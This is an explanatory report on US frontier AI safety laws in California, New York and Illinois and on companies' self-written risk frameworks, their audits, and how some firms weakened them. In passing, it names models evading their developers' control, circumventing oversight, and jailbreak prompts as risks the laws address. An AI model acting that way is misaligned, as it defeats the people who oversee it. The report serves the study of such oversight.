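# Laws that require outside audits of AI companies' risk management but leave the details to the companies

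## Frontier AI safety laws and how audits entered them

Frontier AI safety laws require developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to manage the risk of very large accidents and misuse. California, New York and Illinois enacted such laws between September 2025 and July 2026, and a bill before the US Congress would add a federal one. All of them leave most of the substance to the companies. A company publishes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces severe risks, and is then legally required to follow it. In some versions, an outside auditor also checks, usually once a year, whether the company did so. Three bills in California and New York included an audit requirement, but none of these requirements became law. Illinois was the first state to enact one.

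Suppose a company's framework says that before each release it will test whether the new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and that it will withhold any model scoring above a stated level. The law specifies neither the test nor the level. If the company releases a model without running the test, it has broken its framework and therefore the law. A compliance audit checks for such violations, and an auditor with access to the test records could find this one. But a company can follow its framework and still use a test that is too weak to reveal anything. Catching that requires an adequacy assessment, which is an outside judgment of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to reduce the risk. Both differ from a model evaluation, such as the biological test, which measures what a particular model can do or tends to do and does not examine the company.

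### Whom and what the laws cover

The three states use nearly the same definitions. The ones below come from the final New York text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as Senate Bill 8828.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (individual additions and multiplications). A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these large companies must publish a framework. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold would not have to publish a framework, but it would still have to publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents.

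Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning than the everyday phrase. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
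- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that anyone could have found in similar form elsewhere. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. The damage must come from a "single incident", so if a model committed a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each, a company could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, despite $2 billion in losses.

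The statute describes the framework as a set of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." New York requires it to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow from them, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the response to incidents. Each developer decides how to address these subjects. The penalty clause gives the framework legal force by letting the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large frontier developer fails to comply with its own framework.

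### California's first attempt and the 2024 veto

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or Senate Bill 1047, was the first bill with the audit requirement to reach a governor. Both houses passed it in late August. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a "safety and security protocol," the bill's name for a framework, and publish it with redactions.

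The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an amendment to require audits starting in 2028, and by final passage the start date had moved up to January 1, 2026. From then on, each developer would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted materials and written a report covering the developer's steps to comply, any instances of noncompliance, and its internal controls, which are the roles, records and procedures a company uses to make sure it follows its own rules. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general access to the full version on request. The protocol would also have had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the company had met them.

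This compliance audit covered a whole section of the bill, which imposed substantive duties as well as paperwork. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, which the bill defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or autonomous crimes, or comparably grave harms. They also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. An auditor could hardly report on compliance with those duties without judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

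The bill faced broad opposition. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, along with researchers worried about its effect on openly released models and members of Congress who thought the science was too immature. Anthropic gave the bill measured support. The audits drew less attention than the liability rules or the requirement to be able to shut a model down. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) places audits among the ideas "less central to the debate," but reports the complaint that they would lock in a young field's practices too early.

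Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, and he asked for rules better grounded in evidence. The message does not mention audits, so the veto is poor evidence that a governor would reject an audit requirement on its own.

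### "Trust but verify" and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The report is most often associated with the idea of "trust but verify." Kohler and Klaus had already used the phrase for SB 1047 in October 2024, but in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) credit the report with first setting out the approach. They explain it as an answer to a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong measures, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, lawmakers trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and give public bodies the means to verify the companies'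 claims.

The slogan doesn't specify who should verify. Officials can do some of the work by reading disclosures and incident reports, employees can help by reporting misconduct, and outside assessors can examine a company directly. The working group favored outside assessment. Its report, as quoted in MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), called transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare." California's legislature nonetheless adopted the approach without including outside audits.

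Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, turned the working group's advice into Senate Bill 53. The new bill was much lighter than SB 1047. It did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it did not ban the release of dangerous models. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, noted that it did not prescribe "any particular standards" for the companies' plans. For the hearing on July 16, 2025, the committee proposed amendments, one of which would have required large developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the AI auditing industry, which Bennett described as nascent, time to grow.

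The proposal set the first audit four years later than SB 1047 had and gave the auditor less to do. Because the bill contained no general duty of reasonable care, the auditor would have measured the company against its own document. The audit requirement was dropped before SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The enacted law instead requires a company's framework to describe its use of third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risk, according to MultiState's (2025) summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe verification under SB 53 as a job for government bodies.

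### New York, where the summaries disagree

Four versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) matter here, and much of the confusion about the act comes from mixing them up.

New York's Assembly Bill 6453, introduced in March 2025, contained an audit clause that follows SB 1047 almost word for word. A large developer would have had to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, give the auditor unredacted materials, and publish the report with redactions. As in SB 1047, the audited duties included a ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version of June 3 kept the clause.

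The bill's next print, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped the audit six days later. The only yearly check left was the developer's own review of its protocol. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025) dates this print to June 9 and the Senate's vote to June 12. MultiState reported that the audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, and that the same round of amendments removed the protections for whistleblowers.

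Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature pass a second bill changing it, a common practice among New York governors known as chapter amendments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," and the agreed changes, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought it into line with California's law. The changes replaced the whole article, removing the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and lowering the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

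New York's final RAISE Act does not require an audit. None of its ten sections obliges a developer to hire an auditor or provides for an audit report. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* incorrectly lists audit obligations among the act's duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that neither New York's final law nor California's contains a third-party audit requirement.

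Two passages in the current version of the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) could be mistaken for an audit requirement. A framework must describe how the developer handles "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the report that accompanies each new model must state how far third-party evaluators took part. One could read the first passage as requiring a company to use some outside assessor. Even then, the company would choose the assessor, the subject and the timing, and nobody would have to check whether it had followed its framework. The passage's one practical effect is that a company that commits to outside testing in its framework must carry it out or face the penalties for breaking that framework.

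The superseded drafts have also led to errors in commentary on the law. JD Supra gives its effective date as July 1, 2027, six months later than the date in the statute. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York initially passed an audit requirement and then quietly stripped it. Successive prints of the bill show that sponsors removed the clause before the vote, so neither chamber passed it. State regulators could still add to the law, since it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication requirements. That power does not mention audits, and a rule requiring them would probably be challenged.

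### Illinois and Congress

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor each year begin on January 1, 2028.

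In Congress, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. The bill would go further by adding an adequacy assessment from an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to make such assessments. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of September 2026.

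| Measure | Must a framework be published? | Is an outside audit required? | What does the audit check? | From when? | Is it law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes, with redactions | Yes, yearly | Compliance with the bill's duties, including reasonable care; internal controls | Audits from January 1, 2026 | No; vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No; a July 2025 proposal had yearly audits from 2030 | Not applicable | Framework since January 2026 | Yes, since September 29, 2025 |
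| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No; drafts up to June 3, 2025 had yearly audits | Not applicable | Framework from January 1, 2027 | Yes; signed December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, yearly | Compliance with the act, including the company's own framework; internal controls | Framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Yes; signed July 6, 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes, as proposed | Yes, as proposed | Compliance and, separately, adequacy | No date until enacted | No; in House committee |

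## Risk management frameworks that companies write for themselves

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 depend on a document that the audited company writes. Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten specified topics. The act makes the framework legally binding on the company but sets almost no requirements for what the company writes about each topic.

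### The duty and its ten topics

The company must publish its framework on its website but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The company must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework, two terms that overlap and that the act doesn't define. On a natural reading, a company implements its framework by hiring the people and setting up the procedures it describes, and complies by following those procedures. The penalty clause mentions only a failure to comply.

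The framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic, so a company meets the duty by describing its own practice, whatever that is.

| Topic the framework must cover | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practices | Which ones to adopt and how closely to follow them |
| Thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Which capabilities to test, how, and what score counts as dangerous |
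| Mitigations based on the results of those assessments | Which safeguards to apply and how far they must reduce the risk |
| Review of assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Who reviews them and whether a bad result blocks the release |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Whom to hire, for which models, and with what access |
| Updates to the framework | What triggers an update, and when a modified model needs new disclosures |
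| Cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model | Which attackers the defenses must be able to stop |
| Critical safety incidents | How to detect them and how to respond, apart from reporting them to the state |
| Internal governance | Which officers, committees or checks to set up |
| Risks from the company's internal use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight | Which internal uses to allow and how to supervise them |

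The act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ten topics contain no comparable figures. The topic on mitigations comes closest to requiring safeguards, since a company can hardly describe how it applies mitigations if it applies none. But the act doesn't specify which test result should trigger a safeguard or how well the safeguard must work. It also doesn't forbid a company to release a model after finding its own mitigations inadequate, unless the company's framework forbids it.

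### Changing the framework and making claims about it

A company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate." If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, even to weaken its safeguards. The act sets no standard for the justification, so a company could apparently justify dropping a safeguard by saying that its competitors don't have it.

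Because a company has 30 days to publish a change to its framework, it could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version, and publish the change and its reasons almost a month later. The act leaves unclear whether the old version, still on the website, binds the company in the meantime. The framework must also cover how the company updates it, so a company can choose to restrict itself more tightly. For example, if the framework lets only the board change safety thresholds, a chief executive who relaxed one alone would put the company in breach.

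The rules on false statements apply to anything a company tells the public, not only to its framework. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. A company has a defense only if it can show both that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still break the law.

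Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalties match New York's. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the act without facing a penalty under that clause.

### Two developers who skip the same test

Suppose in 2028 two large developers have published frameworks. Developer A has promised to test every new model before release on 200 questions about making biological weapons, and to withhold any model that answers more than 60 percent correctly. Developer B has promised to "consider appropriate testing" for biological risks. Both then rush to release a model without running any tests.

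Developer A has broken the law by failing to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can prove it with a release date and a missing test record. Developer B has probably not broken the law, because it promised only to consider testing. An email in which a manager considered a test and decided against it would show that the company kept its promise. If nobody at Developer B considered testing, it has also broken the law, but the attorney general would have to prove that nobody did.

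With each new model, a company must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. This requirement widens the gap between the two developers. Developer A has to either reveal that it skipped the test or mislead the public, which would be a second violation, while Developer B can truthfully report that it considered testing and judged none appropriate.

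If both companies run the 200 questions and both models answer 70 percent correctly, Developer A must withhold its model, while Developer B may release one that is equally dangerous.

Developer A could also have stayed within the law by deleting the promise the day before the release and publishing the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Developer B is safe only as long as it doesn't overstate what it does. If its chief executive told reporters that the company tests every model thoroughly for biological risks, the statement would be false and B would be liable for it.

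The law gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because each precise promise creates a way to break the law and a promise to "consider" something creates almost none. A lawyer reviewing Developer A's first draft would have good reason to strike out the 60 percent figure. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, only 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers, but a lawsuit and the publicity around it could cost more than the fine.

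Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, loosened one of its own commitments after missing it, even though no law was involved. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework it has had since September 2023 and whose revisions it logs publicly (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It explained that the delay had allowed for better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. It also concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policies more flexible. Under the Illinois act the delay would have been a violation, though the penalty would presumably have been small because it depends on severity. A company that had promised only to test "regularly" would have had no missed deadline to report.

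### Whether a company could lawfully promise almost nothing

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in a late 2025 brief on California's SB 53 that the law would let a company announce, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks." The same objection applies to the Illinois act, which closely tracks the structure of SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The group also complained that California had no systematic way to verify compliance, which Illinois has addressed by requiring an audit.

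The group first argued that the law requires no particular level of quality. That is correct for Illinois, as the ten topics show. The group also pointed out that SB 53 does not require a company that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk to reduce it. The Illinois act does not require this either, beyond whatever the company has promised.

From this the group infers that a frank description of doing nothing would satisfy the law. That goes a little too far, at least for Illinois. As in New York, a framework must consist of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a company that fails to publish a "compliant document" faces a penalty. A court could well hold that a description of doing nothing is not a protocol to mitigate risks. But a weaker version of the inference holds, because a company could easily avoid that problem. It could write that its chief scientist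 reviews each new model and applies the mitigations she finds appropriate, then add a similar sentence for each of the other topics. The document would describe an approach to each topic but commit the company to almost nothing.

The group adds that a company can drop any stronger commitment by publishing an updated policy. Illinois also requires the company to justify the change, which is a small improvement.

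The objection matters in practice only if companies are also willing to use this freedom. Defenders of these laws can accept the argument so far and still deny that companies will use it. They can argue that publication lets people compare frameworks, and that a company will not want to have the weakest one. They can point to the rules on false statements, which stop a company from publishing a weak framework while advertising a strong one. They can also expect pressure from peers and customers. Once one developer commits to a practice, its rivals find it harder to call that practice impossible, and a bank or hospital choosing a model may ask why only one supplier has adopted it.

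The reply about false statements is sound, but it shows only that companies must describe their frameworks truthfully, and those frameworks can still be weak. The other two replies are predictions about how companies behave, which can be tested against some evidence. The group argues that a legal minimum is missing, and its remedy is a duty to have reasonable safeguards, together with standards written by a government agency.

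### What twelve published frameworks contain

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the risk management organization SaferAI scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that did so, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons.

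Each criterion received a score from 0 percent (the framework does not mention the subject) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider," so the study measures something close to the difference between Developers A and B. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight.

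| Group of criteria | Median score | Best company | Score from combining the best text on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Anthropic scored 34 percent overall and OpenAI 33 percent. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came third with 24 percent. Meta scored 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20 percent and xAI 16 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

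The low scores are less informative than the frameworks' details, because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious and comes from industries with decades of practice. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Most described dangerous capabilities in terms like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful." On information security, Amazon wrote nearly three pages and named its encryption standards, while xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards." If a company wrote only that phrase about cybersecurity under the Illinois act, the attorney general would have to argue that it fails to describe an approach, and nothing in the act would make that easy to argue.

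None of the twelve published frameworks was empty, however, so the extreme case that Americans for Responsible Innovation imagined had not occurred among these companies. Ten scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether a model may go ahead, and OpenAI gave a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The companies wrote their frameworks under a voluntary commitment made in Seoul, and six others that had made the same commitment had published nothing. A legal duty to publish would at least require a framework from any company large enough to be covered.

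The evidence on comparison and peer pressure is less encouraging. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The difference was largest in governance, where the practices are old and well understood. If a rival's example were enough to spread good practice, it would probably have spread in governance first. Banks have long had risk officers and board risk committees, yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer.

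Comparisons between companies are also less clear than their defenders hope. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a site that also counts safety work outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Both rankings may be accurate for what they measure, but they give customers conflicting answers about which company is safer, and each company can quote the ranking that favors it.

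Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both revisions weakened some of the commitments. xAI's February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, in August, dropped the thresholds and replaced "would" with "may" throughout. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had been AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Its new version referred only to "historical rates" and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function."

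In these real cases, a Developer A turned into a Developer B before any state could fine a company for breaking its framework, so fear of penalties cannot fully explain vague language. Stelling and colleagues' main complaint was that the companies gave no clear reasons for the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had learned something or lowered its standards. The Illinois rule on justifications would help with this if the change counted as material.

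The study scores what companies wrote, so a company with excellent unpublished practices would score badly, and one that ignored its own framework could score well. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The study also gives credit for a threshold even if the company has set it too high to catch anything.

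### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, had been the first developer to publish a framework of this kind. Early versions required a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. After the scoring, it dropped this commitment, its best known, in Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

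*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the old and new versions of the company's policy. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It moved more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop theft by states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It will adopt those if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In exchange, it promised two new kinds of document. A Risk Report every three to six months will assess the overall risk from its models and explain its decisions to proceed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap will set public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments.

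Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, if it paused while less careful developers carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be no safer. Second, under the old policy, a finding that a model had reached the next level could have forced the company to stop work, which gave it a strong incentive not to make that finding. A precise promise is easier to check, but it can also give a company a reason to distort the measurement it depends on. Developer A's 60 percent threshold, for example, gives it a motive to choose easy graders or a weak test.

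Williams and Freund at first criticized the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding any transparency. They also objected that Anthropic would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. They eventually came to view the change more favorably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Since its second version, the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. Chris Painter, policy director at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, was gloomier. He took the change as a sign that Anthropic "believes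 it needs to shift into triage mode with its safety plans," according to remarks to TIME reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

The case mostly supports the view that these frameworks are empty. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on safety, yet it dropped a central commitment despite public scrutiny and the example it had set for eleven other companies. Pressure from peers worked against the commitment, since competition was the main reason for dropping it. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. Peer pressure probably has much the same limit, in that it can spread inexpensive improvements but does little to spread expensive ones.

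Anthropic explained the change at length, which gives defenders of publication some support. Stelling and colleagues cited the revision as proof that a company can change its framework openly. Anthropic had released four further versions by July 8, 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Not all of these loosened the policy. An April revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

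Illinois law would not have prevented the rewrite, and Anthropic published the kind of justification the act requires. Smaller edits could be harder to police, because the company is the first to judge whether a change is material. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and described the change in its log as "a minor revision."

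Williams and Freund note that Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, and not through the voluntary policy that drew all this attention. Stelling and colleagues knew of the framework but scored the voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive. Anthropic may have had many reasons for keeping the two apart, but the arrangement is what one would expect from the case of Developers A and B, with the fuller promises in a document whose breach carries no fine. The ban on false statements would still apply to what the company tells the public about its voluntary policy.

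## Fixed rules, required outcomes and required planning

Laws that make a company write and follow its own safety plan predate the AI industry. US regulators introduced them for chemical plants in 1992 and for meat processors in 1996. Scholars have since compared these management-based rules with two more familiar kinds. A prescriptive rule names the specific steps a company must take. An outcome-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose how to reach it. A management-based rule makes a company plan, document and follow its own way of controlling a risk.

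Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of rules by the stage of a company's work they regulate. Management-based rules apply to the company's planning, prescriptive rules to its actions, and outcome-based rules to the results.

### One duty written three ways

A legislature that wants large frontier developers to protect their model weights from theft could write the duty in any of the three forms.

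| Kind of rule | How the duty might read | What an inspector would check | How a company could comply and still lose its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Encrypt the weights, let nobody copy them without the approval of two named employees, and let no more than 50 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold them | Settings, approval logs and traffic records | The thief uses a route that the drafters did not foresee |
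| Outcome-based | Make sure that ten hired experts cannot extract the weights in 90 days of trying | The result of the attempt | The real thief has more people or more time |
| Management-based | Identify who might steal the weights and how, choose defenses, write them down, follow them and review them every year | The plan, and records of whether the company followed it | The plan assumes a weak thief |

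The outcome-based version uses a staged attack because real thefts are hard to detect. A rule that forbade losing the weights could be enforced only after a theft, and a company might never notice that someone had copied its files.

A strict enough test can also remove the freedom that an outcome-based rule is supposed to leave companies. *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* (2018), by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, gives an example from diesel engines. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut its limit for one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most manufacturers had only one technology that could meet it. If the ten experts in the table had a year and a government's resources, a company might be able to pass the test only by keeping the model's weights on machines with no outside connection.

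The Illinois act's main duty, to write a framework and follow it, is management-based. This duty covers the protection of unreleased weights. The act also has a few prescriptive rules, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have added a duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harms. That resembles a fourth kind of rule in the National Academies' scheme, a general duty to achieve safe results, with liability for failure.

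The promises in a framework can take any of these forms. Developer A's promise to run 200 questions about biological weapons before each release is a prescriptive rule, which the Illinois act would make binding on Developer A alone.

According to the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, people often mislabel management-based rules as "performance-based" because both kinds leave companies some freedom. A law can therefore be called "performance-based" without requiring any particular level of safety.

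### When required planning suits a problem

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice between fixed rules, required outcomes and required planning on how easily a government can learn what it needs to know. If it can easily measure the result, it can require an outcome. If companies are similar and their technology is stable, the government can work out which steps are effective and set fixed rules requiring them. Required planning makes most sense when the government can do neither but can still judge whether a company plans well and follows through.

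US meat inspection is an example of required planning. For most of the twentieth century, inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also make products as different as ground beef and meat-topped pizza, so one set of instructions would suit few of them. Since 1996, each plant has had to list the hazards at every stage of its production, identify the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and record what it does when a measurement goes over the limit. The company chooses the limits, much as an AI developer chooses its capability thresholds.

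Frontier AI clearly meets one of the two conditions, because nobody can measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and a year without one is weak evidence about it. The other condition is that the industry not be uniform, and Coglianese and Lazer call an industry uniform only if its companies operate alike and its technology stays much the same over time. The large AI developers are few and do broadly similar things, but their methods change every year. A prescriptive rule might therefore fit all of them when a legislature passes it but none two years later. This is a stronger reason to update rules quickly than to let each company have different ones.

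The conditions can also differ between parts of the same problem. US pipeline rules, as the National Academies describe them, treat three causes of failure differently. Corrosion is well understood, so operators must protect steel pipe with a low-voltage current. For pressure, the regulator supplies a formula for the safe maximum and lets designers choose the steel and the wall thickness. Damage from digging depends on who lives and works near the pipe, so each operator must write its own prevention program, and must also join a system that people call before they dig. An AI law could likewise prescribe some security measures for model weights and leave the testing of new capabilities to company plans.

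### Why a company may prefer not to look

A legislature that chooses required planning must also decide whether to require companies to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. Coglianese and Lazer model the company's decisions. Planning costs the company *C* and reveals *M*, its net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Before planning, the company knows only the expected value of *M*, written *E(M)*. Without a law, it plans if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and it carries out the plan if *M* is greater than zero. A law can add a penalty *P1* for not planning and a penalty *P2* for planning but not carrying out the plan. The company will then carry out even a plan that produces a net loss, provided the loss is smaller than *P2*.

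Penalizing companies only for breaking their plans can discourage them from planning, as a numerical example in the paper shows. A company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so it plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million on it, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the company is better off not planning.

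The Illinois act requires both steps, so a developer cannot refuse to plan, but it can still make little effort to look for risks. Anthropic cited the incentive to do this when it dropped its commitment to pause. Coglianese and Lazer expect companies to write plans that minimize their own costs if a regulator cannot evaluate how they plan. A compliance audit leaves much of this problem unsolved because it does not evaluate the plan itself.

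Massachusetts requires factories to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but does not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities still said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Reducing chemical use often saves money, so factories that had already paid for the analysis often had a financial reason to act on it. Withholding a finished AI model costs money, so a developer required only to plan for this would have much less reason to follow through.

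### The premises behind flexibility

The general argument for letting companies choose their own safeguards depends on four premises: companies know more than regulators, good practice changes fast, companies want roughly what the public wants, and someone can check the companies' choices. Some of these premises hold considerably better than others for frontier AI.

An AI developer knows more than its regulator because it sees its training runs, unreleased models and security failures, and outsiders see almost none of this unless the developer shares it. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that the expertise a company needs to find a hidden hazard also helps it keep the hazard hidden. A company can also know more than its regulator and still not know enough. When the US pipeline regulator began to require management programs, it expected operators to become skilled at modeling their risks.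 According to the National Academies, this took longer than expected, and the regulator had to develop its own models.

The premise about change is also true, and it is a strong reason not to write technical details into a statute. Even when a US agency's rule refers to an industry standard, the agency must ordinarily amend the rule before a newer version of the standard applies. But the premise shows only that someone must be able to revise the details quickly, and that could be an agency. Some details also change more slowly than others. Encryption, access logs and approval by two people are old practices that will probably outlast the current generation of models.

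Companies' interests match the public's more closely on some subjects than on others. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable possessions, so it has strong reasons to guard them. But the developer's losses from a theft would be mostly commercial, while an attack using the stolen model could harm anyone. Liability narrows this gap only up to what the company can pay. A company worth $5 billion has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one, and the National Academies add that managers may discount a disaster they expect to happen after they have left. Interests diverge most when safety means delaying or withholding a product, and frameworks exist largely for such decisions.

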